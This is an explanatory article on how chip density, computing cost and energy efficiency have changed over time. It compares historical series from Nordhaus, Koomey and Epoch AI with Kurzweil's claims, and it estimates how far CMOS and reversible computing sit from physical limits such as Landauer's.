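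| Node | May 2026 roadmap | Other 2026 roadmap | Gate pitch | Cell height | Cell density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A14 | 2028 | 2028 | 45 nm | – | – |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 2031 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5× |
| A7 | 2033 | 2034 | 42 nm | – | – |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 2036–37 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4× |
| A3 | 2038 | 2040 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2× |
| A2 | 2041 | 2043 | – | – | – |

The gate pitch stays at 42 nm for about five years because it must fit a gate, an insulating spacer on each side and a metal contact. A 14 nm gate, two 6 nm spacers and a 16 nm contact would fill it. A shorter gate leaks more current, thinner spacers add capacitance, and a narrower contact has more resistance.

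From N2 to A3, a cell becomes about 3.2 times smaller. Bringing the gates and wires closer together accounts for a factor of about 1.6. The other factor of two comes from reducing the number of tracks from six to three, mostly by stacking the transistors. If A3 arrives in 2038, logic density will have doubled about every seven years since N2. Doubling every two years would have multiplied it by more than 64 over the same period.

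DonanımHaber also gives a factor of 3.2, but for finer pitch alone, and a factor of 10 to 12 once stacking and better design are included. Its 3.2 matches the square of the improvement in metal pitch, from about 25 to 14 nm. Squaring is only right if the spacing between gates shrinks as fast as the spacing between wires, and in imec's plan the gate spacing hardly changes. Reaching the factor of 10 to 12 would therefore take several stacked layers of logic, with extra silicon and heat.

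The expected date for stacked transistors (CFETs) keeps slipping. *FinFETを超えるGAA構造の威力！ Samsung推進のMBCFETが実現する高性能チップの未来* (大原, 2026) described a January imec roadmap that had CFETs arriving around 2032, and the May version had them in 2033. 凤凰网 reported that Vandenameele said in November they would not be commercially ready until the A5 node in 2036. That need not delay A5, which was already due in 2035 or 2036, but manufacturers would have to build A7 with nanosheets, an option imec had mentioned in September. A3 has slipped too. Xataka's *Los chips de 0,3 nm tienen fecha definitiva* cites an imec slide from about a year earlier that had it in 2035.

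### Does a transistor still get cheaper?

Moore's law began as a claim about the cheapest way to make a component, and higher density lowers the cost of each component only if the price of a wafer rises more slowly than density. When density doubled, a manufacturer could charge almost twice as much for a wafer and still sell each transistor for less. A14 increases density by 20 percent, so a 20 percent rise in the wafer price would cancel the saving, if yields are equal.

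An Steegen of imec used the term "happy scaling era" for the years when each node doubled the number of transistors per area at the same cost. About a decade ago, she said the industry had already been off that path for 10 to 12 years. The number of transistors was still doubling, but smaller devices brought diminishing returns. Luc Van den hove, Vandenameele's predecessor, later spoke at imec of a "cost wall" and said chips had to become more complex to make up for exploding costs.

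TSMC's product plans suggest that customers now weigh each improvement against its price. The company will offer processes both with and without backside power, because makers of data-centre processors will pay for the feature but it may cost too much for phones. The steady, steep fall in the cost of a transistor that Moore described in 2003 has ended, but outsiders can't say with confidence whether a transistor costs less on N2 than on the previous node, because manufacturers keep most wafer prices confidential.

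### How well did people predict the end?

In February 2016, the Christian Science Monitor's *Moore's law is coming to an end. Blame quantum uncertainty* said that researchers would start to run into fundamental limits between 2022 and 2026 unless they found new materials or new quantum effects. In 2026, three companies are making denser chips, still with silicon channels. The article described the circuits of its day as "just 14 nanometers across", but that was the name of the node, not a measurement. The transistors were several times larger, so engineers had more room to shrink them than the name implied.

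The industry's own 2015 roadmap came closer. It forecast that by 2021 shrinking transistors would no longer be economical and manufacturers would increase density by building upwards, according to Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016). The date was too early, since dimensions are still shrinking a little. The metal pitch went from 23 nm at the 3 nm node to 22 nm at N2, according to benb's notes on imec's 2025 roadmap, *IMEC Roadmap to 2A on TechTechPotato*. The forecast was right about the move towards building upwards, but too optimistic about how soon stacked logic transistors would take over.

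*Looking to the Future* quotes the same roadmap mocking predictions of the end, which it said had appeared every five to ten years since the 1980s. In 2021 the hardware writer Veedrac similarly argued that transistor scaling had not stalled, that so many false alarms were a reason to distrust the next one, and that progress would roughly match the industry's official roadmap until 2028. N2 and 18A support the claim that scaling had not stalled. The official roadmap has since become a poor measure of progress, because its 2024 edition was still unfinished in January 2026 and, as 大原 notes, few in the industry consult it. Past false alarms are also weak evidence about pace, since density could keep rising for decades and still double only once every ten years.

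Optimists got the pace wrong as well. In 2020 imec forecast that transistor density would roughly follow Moore's law for another eight to ten years, but TSMC's plans for A14 and A13 fall far short of that. The number of transistors on a whole chip was still close to Moore's projection in 2020, according to Samavedam's *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, because companies also made bigger chips.

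## Has progress in computing been accelerating?

Progress in computing has sped up in some periods and slowed in others, and the pattern depends on what is measured. The cost of a computation fell faster after about 1985 than before. Energy efficiency has improved more slowly since 2000. The computing power that companies put into the largest AI systems is growing much faster than either of these is improving, but mostly because companies are buying more chips and electricity.

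### What acceleration looks like on a chart

For a quantity V that changes over time, such as operations per second per dollar, the growth rate is

g = d(ln V)/dt

and the doubling time is ln 2 / g. The slope of the line on a logarithmic chart is proportional to g, so steady exponential growth gives a straight line and acceleration bends it upward. The difference soon becomes large. Doubling every two years for 20 years multiplies a quantity by about 1,000. If the doubling time drops to one year at the halfway point, the factor is about 33,000.

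A trend line can also bend for reasons that have little to do with better technology. The chart's makers may switch to a different kind of machine or unit, or buyers may start to spend more.

### Two centuries of computing cost

The economist Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from clerks working by hand to the personal computers of 2006. He measures computing power in multiples of one person calculating on paper, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. His cost of a computation includes the price of the machine, spread over its life, and the cost of running it.

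No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several. He used the speed of addition for devices up to about 1944, formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory size for early computers, and standard sets of programs for later ones. Errors can build up when tests are linked over a trillionfold range in performance, so a colleague checked the index by timing a personal computer on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the index's figure of 410 billion.

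From 1850 to 2006, the cost of a computation, adjusted for inflation, fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Nearly all of the fall came after 1945. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. Nordhaus states his rates logarithmically, so halving the cost every year counts as a rate of 69 percent.

| Period | Fall in cost per year (logarithmic) | Time for the cost to halve | Improvement at that rate over ten years |
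|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century | 1.06× |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years | 90× |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years | 70× |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years | 40× |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years | 9× |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years | 1,700× |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years | 440× |

In these numbers, progress sped up sharply around 1945 and again around 1985, and it slowed in every decade in between. Both accelerations are statistically strong, but the slowdown after 1975 is borderline, and Nordhaus left its cause an open question.

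The sample may be part of the cause. The typical machine in his data had half as much memory in the 1980s as in the 1970s, even though memory kept getting cheaper, probably because small personal computers had joined the large machines in the sample. Such a shift can make progress look slow when the small machines first appear, and fast once they catch up.

Even so, the cost of computing probably did fall faster after 1980. Nordhaus estimates that it fell by 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64 percent a year afterwards. For personal computers between 1992 and 2002, a different set of test programs showed a decline of 52 percent a year, compared with 62 percent in his own index. Even the lower figure is well above the rate before 1980. US government price indexes show much smaller declines for computers since 1990, between 18 and 31 percent a year. But these indexes track a computer's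 parts and features rather than what it can do, and a growing share of a computer's price pays for things like disks and software.

The fast period overlaps the years when Dennard scaling worked best, as manufacturers lowered supply voltages and raised clock speeds. The series ends in 2006, soon after clock speeds stopped rising.

### Computations per kilowatt-hour

Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, built a similar series for computations per kilowatt-hour. The data from 1946 to 2009 fit a straight line on a logarithmic chart very well. In slides from a talk, Koomey (2010) gave a doubling time of 1.6 years for all computers and 1.5 years for personal computers. Energy efficiency had improved slightly faster, doubling every 1.35 years, among the vacuum-tube computers that came before transistors.

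According to *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011), the steps engineers took to make computers faster also made them more efficient, whatever kind of switch the computers used. This is partly because a smaller tube, like a smaller transistor, has less capacitance.

Koomey later looked separately at the years after 2000 in the same data and found a slowdown that the straight line had obscured. The doubling time for efficiency at full load had lengthened to 2.6 years, as he explains in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*. He attributes this to the end of Dennard scaling, which he dates to about 2000. That is a few years before leakage forced manufacturers to stop thinning the gate insulator, but voltages and efficiency did not have to stall in the same year.

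Efficiency improves about 76-fold in a decade at the old pace and about 14-fold at the new one. Nine slower years made little difference to the fit because the whole series covers about twelve orders of magnitude. A good straight-line fit over a long period is therefore weak evidence about the trend in its final years.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the best-known claim of acceleration. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted how much computing speed $1,000 could buy with each of 49 well-known calculators and computers of the twentieth century. The points on his logarithmic chart curved upward. He found that speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He called this double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself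 grows exponentially, and explained it with an equation based on the idea that better computers help design the next ones.

Kurzweil also published a formula that he fitted to the data:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The formula's slope gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. Nordhaus's rates, taken from about five times as many devices, do not follow this steady trend. The cost of a computation was halving every year and a half around 1950, faster than the formula's 2.2 years, and about every three years around 1980, slower than the formula's 1.5.

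Much of the shape of Kurzweil's curve depends on its start date. His first period runs from 1910 to 1950, and doubling every three years would multiply performance by about 10,000. In Nordhaus's data, the first 35 years contributed very little of the gain, and electronic machines supplied nearly all of it at the end. Averaging over the whole period combines decades of little progress and a sudden jump into one moderate rate. A chart from 1945 to 1985 would show progress slowing down, while one from 1965 to 1995 would show it speeding up more dramatically than Kurzweil claimed.

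A chart can also exaggerate progress by switching from one kind of machine to another. By Nordhaus's figures, IBM's stock supercomputer in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a Dell personal computer in 2004. Two years of ordinary progress account for a factor of roughly three, which leaves a factor of about ten between the two kinds of machine. Suppose a chart starts with large institutional machines and ends 30 years later with personal computers, and the performance per dollar of each kind doubles every two years. The switch adds a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings, to the 15 real ones, so the apparent doubling time drops from two years to 1.6. A list of famous computers is likely to include such a switch, because the famous machines went from room-sized in the 1950s to desktop in the 1980s.

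From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil's chart is a projection. It also switches units, from ordinary calculations to the simple calculations of a neural network, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper. He estimated that this change moves the curve forward by about six years.

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023. *Chip performance per dollar*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar for the AI chips sold at the end of 2025. If a 16-bit operation counts as 16 bit-operations, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second, less than 1/200 of what he projected. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 and counting 4-bit operations instead still leaves a shortfall of a factor of about 30. The comparison favours Kurzweil, because these chips specialise in neural-network arithmetic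 and the figure leaves out the price of the rest of the computer.

Kurzweil was right that rapid progress in computing began before the integrated circuit and continued through several changes of technology. Nordhaus and Koomey found the same thing from the 1940s on. The evidence that the growth rate itself keeps rising is much weaker, and the record since 2001 counts against that claim.

### AI chips per dollar and per watt

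Epoch AI's series for performance per dollar begins in 2023, weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, and adjusts for inflation. The fitted trend is growth of 49 percent a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. That is slower than the one-year doubling in Nordhaus's data for 1985 to 2006, and close to the average for 1945 to 1980.

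The comparison is rough because the two series measure different things. Nordhaus priced whole computers and included running costs, while Epoch AI looks only at chips. The price of a chip also includes the seller's profit. If demand for AI drives up profits, performance per dollar rises more slowly than the technology improves, and it can rise faster later if competition pushes prices down. Three years is too short to distinguish a lasting change in the trend from a fluctuation.

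*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) has the best recent figures on energy efficiency. It compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers, which are large groups of AI chips on a single campus, and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Their performance per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 a year from 2019 to 2025, and almost all of the gain came from more efficient chips. This growth rate gives a doubling time of about 2.4 years, so the energy efficiency of AI hardware has kept improving at roughly the post-Dennard rate. Koomey's doubling time was 2.6 years for computers after 2000, compared with 1.6 years earlier.

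### From the A100 to the B200

Comparing two NVIDIA processors, the A100 and the B200, shows where the gains in a chip come from. The A100 came out in 2020. The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which NVIDIA announced in 2024 and was still selling in 2026.

According to NVIDIA's specifications, the A100 has 54 billion transistors on one die and performs up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 400 watts. The newer B200 has 208 billion transistors on two dies and draws up to 1,000 watts. It performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations. The B200's 4-bit speed is about 29 times the A100's 16-bit speed.

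| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| A second die of about the same size | 2.0 |
| More transistors in the same area | 1.9 |
| More operations from each transistor | 1.9 |
| 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 4.0 |
| All together | 29 |

The second die doubles the silicon without shrinking the transistors. Miniaturisation accounts for most of the 1.9-fold increase in density. Each transistor also contributes more operations, because the clock runs faster and because NVIDIA devoted a larger share of the chip to specialised circuits that multiply grids of numbers. Smaller transistors helped raise the clock speed, so miniaturisation accounts for part of that increase too. Even if it accounted for all of the increases in density and clock speed, it would contribute a factor of 1.9 × 1.9, or about 3.6, out of the total factor of 29.

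The largest single factor is the use of shorter numbers. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the extra speed is useful only where a neural network works with such coarse arithmetic. Epoch AI's unit removes this effect if it weights operations by their length, since 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations contain as many bits as 2,250 trillion 16-bit ones. The A100 could also use shorter numbers in whole-number form, so comparing the two fastest figures overstates the improvement for some tasks.

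The table has no row for power because power applies to all of its categories. At equal precision, the B200 is 7.2 times as fast and draws 2.5 times as much power, so it is about 2.9 times as efficient. Over the nearly four years between the two announcements, efficiency therefore improved by a little over 30 percent a year, in line with the trend that Pilz and colleagues found. A buyer limited to the same electricity supply would gain a factor of 2.9, rather than the 29 suggested by comparing the fastest advertised speeds.

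### Bigger machines

Companies have increased the performance of their largest machines much faster than chips have improved. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2019 to 2025, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and power requirements by a factor of 2.0.

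Dividing the growth by power instead of by chips gives a clearer view of the physics. More efficient hardware contributed a factor of 1.34 a year, and the rest came from drawing more electricity. Because the factors multiply, their shares are shares of the logarithm, and efficiency accounts for about a third of the growth. (Pilz and colleagues fitted each trend separately, so 1.34 times 2.0 gives slightly more than 2.5.)

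Between 1993 and 2006, the fastest machine on the TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers, improved by 87 percent a year, or 1.87 times, according to Nordhaus. An increase from 1.87 to 2.5 times a year is an acceleration, but the two figures are not quite comparable. The TOP500 tests machines on a scientific calculation that needs high-precision numbers, while Pilz and colleagues add up the theoretical top speed of the chips at 16 bits.

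The start date matters here as well. Some of the 2017 and 2018 systems that Pilz and colleagues found lie well above the later trend, and including them would probably lower the growth rate. In early 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 27,648 NVIDIA chips. In March 2025 it was Colossus, which belonged to the AI company xAI and had 200,000 chips. Colossus was a little over 50 times as fast. Between these two machines, speed grew about 1.9 times a year, only slightly faster than in the TOP500 of the 1990s. The fitted rate is higher because the other machines in the top ten started far behind Summit and caught up.

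Newer figures, however, suggest that the largest sites may be growing faster than they did before 2025. Colossus used the H100 and a closely related chip, and Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the largest known AI data centre had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. That is 7.5 times the capacity of Colossus about 20 months earlier, or growth of 3.3 times a year. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, though, and a data centre may house more than one supercomputer.

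The world's total supply has not followed the same pattern. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, more slowly than in the surge of 2023, according to an October 2026 analysis from Epoch AI. In one example of this growth from Epoch AI, the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent, and a shift to more powerful models raised the average computing power per chip by 21 percent.

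This kind of growth runs into limits outside the chip. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if the trends continued to June 2030, the leading supercomputer would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. They expect electricity to be the tightest constraint, though companies could spread one training run over several sites.

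### Longer runs

Training compute, the total number of operations that developers use to train a model, grows faster still. It has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for the most advanced language models, according to Epoch AI. Pilz and colleagues put the growth at four to five times a year since 2010 for notable AI models of all kinds.

The total number of operations a program performs is the machine's top speed multiplied by the share of that speed the program achieves and by the time it runs. If machine speed grew at the same rate as that of the leading supercomputers, it explains only part of the growth in total operations.

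| Factor in training compute | Growth of 4× a year | Growth of 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.6× (34%) | 1.6× (29%) |
| More chips | 1.6× (34%) | 1.6× (29%) |
| Longer runs and everything else | 1.6× (32%) | 2.0× (42%) |

"Everything else" includes longer runs, but developers may also give a run a larger share of the machine, combine machines at different sites, keep the chips busier, or move from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Longer runs therefore account for at most the last row, and probably less.

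The growth in the last row can't continue for long. At 1.6 times a year, a one-month run would grow to more than ten months in five years, and by then its developer could have bought much better chips. Chips also can't be in use more than 100% of the time. Once developers have used up these gains, training compute can grow only as fast as the machines do now, unless developers build machines faster.

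### Which lines bend upward

Converting the series to doubling times puts them on one scale.

| Series | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computations per dollar (Nordhaus) | 1.9 years, 1945–1980 | 1.1 years, 1980–2006 | Accelerated |
| Computations per dollar (Nordhaus, then Epoch AI for chips) | 1.1 years, 1980–2006 | 1.7 years since 2023 | Probably slowed |
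| Computations per unit of energy (Koomey) | 1.6 years, 1946–2009 | 2.6 years after 2000 | Slowed |
| Energy efficiency since 2000 (Koomey, then Pilz and colleagues for AI) | 2.6 years after 2000 | 2.4 years, 2019–2025 | Steady |
| Largest machines (TOP500, then Pilz and colleagues) | 13 months, 1993–2006 | 9 months, 2019–2025 | Accelerated |
| Training compute (Pilz and colleagues, then Epoch AI) | 5.9 months since 2010 | 5.2 months since 2020 | Roughly steady |

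The training compute row compares two different groups of models over overlapping periods, so the small difference is not good evidence of a change. Logic density is another series that slowed. It doubled in under two years around 2000, but doubling now takes closer to ten years in the manufacturers' plans.

The series most closely tied to transistor physics have slowed or held steady. The recent acceleration is in the size of machines, driven mostly by spending and electricity. On the figures above, better chips supply about 30 percent of the growth in training compute. Between the A100 and the B200, at equal precision, density supplied a third of the gain, or two thirds if miniaturisation also gets credit for every extra operation per transistor. By this rough estimate, smaller transistors would account for between a tenth and a fifth of the growth in frontier training compute.

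## How efficient could computers become before physics stops them?

Conventional chips could perhaps become a few hundred times more energy efficient than those on sale in 2026. Going much further would require computers that recover the energy of their signals and avoid erasing information, and engineers have so far built only small test circuits of that kind. The physical limits on how much a kilogram of matter can compute are more than 30 orders of magnitude away, too far to be useful for forecasting.

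### Tight and loose limits

*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) separates tight limits, which real machines come close to, from loose ones, which no machine is near. A tight limit affects what engineers can do now, but only as long as its assumptions hold. For example, manufacturers have repeatedly printed features finer than a simple reading of the diffraction limit allows by changing the masks and the lighting.

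In 1988, Fisher used the finite speed of signals to derive a minimum time for a computation, a limit that Markov considers reasonably tight. In t steps, a signal on a flat chip can reach about t² processing units, each of which can perform t steps, so at most about t³ steps can contribute to the answer. A job of 10¹² steps therefore takes at least about 10⁴ units of time, however many processors the chip has. In a solid block, the signal can reach about t³ units, so the minimum drops to about 10³, a much smaller gain than the number of added processors would suggest.

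Limits on energy are looser, so engineers have more to gain there.

### The limit for CMOS

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many operations per joule a chip of the present kind could ever perform. They considered 4-bit numbers, the shortest that seemed useful for AI, and added up the energy lost in transistors and in wires:

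energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Enough to keep heat from flipping the switch |
| N, switches per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | The design of a small multiplier, plus overheads |
| C, wire capacitance per millimetre | 0.02 to 0.2 picofarads | Today's value at the top, a tenfold improvement at the bottom |
| L, length of wire per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the gate pitch |
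| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Studies of low-voltage circuits, and an industry forecast |

Both ends of the range for N are based on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers with about 300 transistors. The lower figure, 30, assumes that a tenth of them switch each time. The upper figure, about 3,000, allows ten times as many transistors for control circuits and assumes that all of them switch. A tenfold overhead seems realistic because NVIDIA's H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve that purpose, that is ten times what a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

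Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu left out a possible third term, leakage, because transistors with fins leak far less than older designs. Eighty billion of them, the number of transistors in an H100, might lose only a hundredth of a watt in total. At 10 nanoamperes per transistor, a figure from older designs, the H100 would leak 520 watts, most of the chip's power.

At the geometric mean of each range, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per FLOP, which gives roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP/J. The published central estimate is about half that, 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. It comes from thousands of random draws from these ranges, and in most draws either the transistors or the wires use much more energy than the other. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

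The optimistic end of the range is doubtful. A transistor's current changes at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts on the gate, so with a 0.1-volt supply the "on" current can be at most 46 times the leakage. If the leakage is as small as the model requires, the "on" current is also so small that charging a typical wire would take microseconds instead of a fraction of a nanosecond. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that leakage is negligible only if the voltage stays high enough.

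### How much room a 2026 chip has

The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit FLOP/J. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu compared this with their 4-bit limit by dividing the limit by 16, because multiplying numbers four times as long takes about 16 times the energy. The result was 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. In their summary, they give a likely range of 50 to 1,000 times.

NVIDIA's B200, still on sale in 2026, works with 4-bit numbers directly and performs 9 × 10¹² FLOP/J at its top speed.

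| Comparison | Limit (FLOP/J) | Chip (FLOP/J) | Remaining factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹² | 207 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.25 × 10¹² | 130 |
| B200, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 9 × 10¹² | 520 |

The two results for the B200 differ because the chip runs only four times faster with 4-bit numbers, while the conversion assumes a factor of 16. That factor holds for multiplication but not for moving data. The figure of 520 fits the model better because both sides of the comparison use 4-bit numbers, so no conversion is needed.

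Reaching that limit would take large improvements in wires and voltages. Suppose instead that wire capacitance stays at today's value, the supply voltage can't go below 0.5 volts, and the gate pitch stops shrinking at 38 nm, which an industry roadmap forecast for 2037 and which is close to imec's plan for 2038. With 300 switches per FLOP, the limit drops to about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, only about 40 times the B200's efficiency. At the recent rate of improvement for AI supercomputers, 1.34 times a year, chips would improve by a factor of 40 in about 12 years and a factor of 520 in about 21.

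An energy limit also limits how cheap computing can get. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If hardware prices kept falling, electricity would become the larger expense, and after that only better efficiency or cheaper power could make computation much cheaper.

### Why erasing a bit costs heat

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM found a limit on the efficiency of any machine that erases information, whether it uses CMOS or another technology.

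A box that holds a single gas molecule can store one bit, with the molecule in the left half for 0 and in the right half for 1. Erasing the bit means getting the molecule into the left half wherever it was before. One way is to remove the partition and slowly push in a piston from the right until the volume has halved. A gas of one molecule at temperature T exerts a pressure of k_BT/v in a volume v. Adding up pressure times change in volume during the compression gives the work done by the piston:

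W = k_BT × ln(v / ½v) = k_BT ln 2

The molecule's average energy depends only on the temperature, which has not changed, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin, each erasure releases about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, so one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

A cleverer mechanism can't avoid releasing heat when it erases a bit. Frank (2018) explains in *Back to the Future* that the basic laws of physics run equally well in both directions, so two different states of an isolated system can never turn into the same state. When a computer sets a bit to 0 regardless of what it was, the information about its old value must therefore pass into the random motion of the surroundings. This raises their entropy by at least k_B ln 2, which at temperature T means releasing at least k_B T ln 2 of heat. According to Markov, an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012.

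Since the limit is proportional to temperature, a colder computer can erase a bit with less heat, but refrigeration also takes energy. Moving heat from 4 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin takes at least 74 times as much energy as the heat itself. Adding the two gives a minimum total of 300/4 × k_B × 4 × ln 2, which equals the limit at room temperature. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that works at −269°C and switches with an estimated five times the minimum energy. The energy needed for cooling considerably reduces its claimed millionfold advantage over current chips.

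### Testing the estimate of six orders of magnitude

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, used Landauer's limit to estimate how far chip technology could improve. Their note, which they call rough, is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it loses 8. They rounded this up to 10 erasures to allow for intermediate steps:

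3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J

Chips at the time achieved about 10¹³ FLOP/J, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Based on the factor of 200 above, Davidson and colleagues attribute about two of these to CMOS, the present technology, so most of the improvement they consider possible would require a different one.

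Ten erasures is far too few for a circuit made of ordinary gates. Every gate, including those that compute intermediate results, overwrites its previous output when it receives new inputs. An 8-bit version of the multiplier that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu considered has 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders. With five gates in a full adder and two in a half adder, the multiplier has 320 gates and erases up to 320 bits per multiplication. To erase only ten, it would have to undo its intermediate results instead of overwriting them. This is reversible computing, but Davidson and colleagues present their figure as the limit for irreversible computers.

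Reliable switches also need far more energy than the Landauer minimum of k_BT ln 2. The chance that heat pushes a switch over an energy barrier E is roughly exp(−E/k_BT). A billion transistors that each switch a billion times a second will switch about 3 × 10²⁵ times in a year. To expect fewer than one error in that year, the barrier must be at least 59 k_BT. A switch that turns this energy into heat each time uses 85 times the Landauer minimum.

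| Assumption for an 8-bit operation | FLOP/J | Orders of magnitude above 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 erasures at k_BT ln 2 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 |
| 320 erasures at k_BT ln 2 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 5.0 |
| 10 erasures at 59 k_BT | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 |
| 320 erasures at 59 k_BT | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 3.1 |

Computers that work the way today's chips do could therefore become only about three orders of magnitude more efficient, even ignoring the energy used in their wires. A switch does not have to waste the energy of its barrier, because a circuit that raises and lowers the barrier slowly can recover most of it. So the full 6.5 orders of magnitude are available only to a computer that recovers nearly all of its signal energy and undoes its intermediate results.

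### How reversible computing avoids the limit

Landauer's limit applies when a computer merges two states into one. An operation that turns each possible state into its own distinct result loses no information and has no minimum energy use. Landauer saw that a computer could work this way by keeping every intermediate result, but he thought this only postponed erasing them until the memory was full.

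His younger colleague Charles Bennett solved this problem in a 1973 paper. In his method, the computer works out its answer, copies it to blank memory, and then runs the whole calculation backwards, which restores the working memory to its starting state. Works in Progress compares this to a hiker retracing their steps and removing every trace of the trip. If the inputs are kept, a billion-step calculation with a 32-bit answer then leaves 32 bits to erase instead of billions.

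Preparing the blank memory takes energy. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, point out that a calculation can appear to gain information for almost no energy if this preparation is left out. A reversible computer that runs for years and reuses its memory must still use at least the energy set by Landauer's limit to erase each result it eventually discards.

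Frank argues that gates such as AND and OR can be reversible, although researchers often say they can't be because nobody can work out the two inputs from the one output. Real gates, Frank points out, don't consume their inputs. If an OR gate's output is known to be 0 beforehand and its inputs stay in place, the gate never turns two possible starting states into the same final state. The circuit can later return the output to 0 by running the same step backwards.

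Losing no information is not enough, because an ordinary circuit also wastes energy by switching abruptly. A supply at a fixed voltage loses ½CV² in the resistance of the wires each time it charges a capacitance, however small that resistance is. In adiabatic circuits, the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time τ. The current is then small, and the loss is about

(RC/τ) × CV²

which can be as small as the designer likes if τ is long enough. The supply later falls just as gradually and takes the charge back, usually into an oscillating circuit that works as both clock and power source.

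### What it costs

By this formula, an adiabatic circuit must run ten times more slowly to lose a tenth as much energy. This is the main drawback of adiabatic circuits, because a buyer then needs ten times as many to do the same work in the same time. At 2023 prices, the buyer would have spent $300,000 on ten H100s instead of $30,000 on one, to save about $2,700 in electricity over five years. Reversible chips become attractive if circuits get much cheaper relative to power, or if heat is what stops designers from packing circuits more tightly.

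Leakage sets a further limit. A slower circuit has more time to leak, so its total loss has the form a/τ + bτ, where τ is the time an operation takes and b is proportional to the leakage. The minimum loss is 2√(ab), so reducing the leakage a hundredfold lowers it only tenfold, and the circuit has to run ten times more slowly to reach it.

Reversible circuits are also larger. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a program that converts ordinary circuit designs into adiabatic ones, lists extra inputs with known values, extra outputs that nobody needs, and circuitry to undo each calculation. Without the circuitry for undoing calculations, the charge cannot return to the supply and the circuit loses the full CV². The program therefore compares these overheads with the energy saved for each circuit. The approach best suits highly repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy, such as multiplying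 large grids of numbers in AI.

### Frank's case and the test chips

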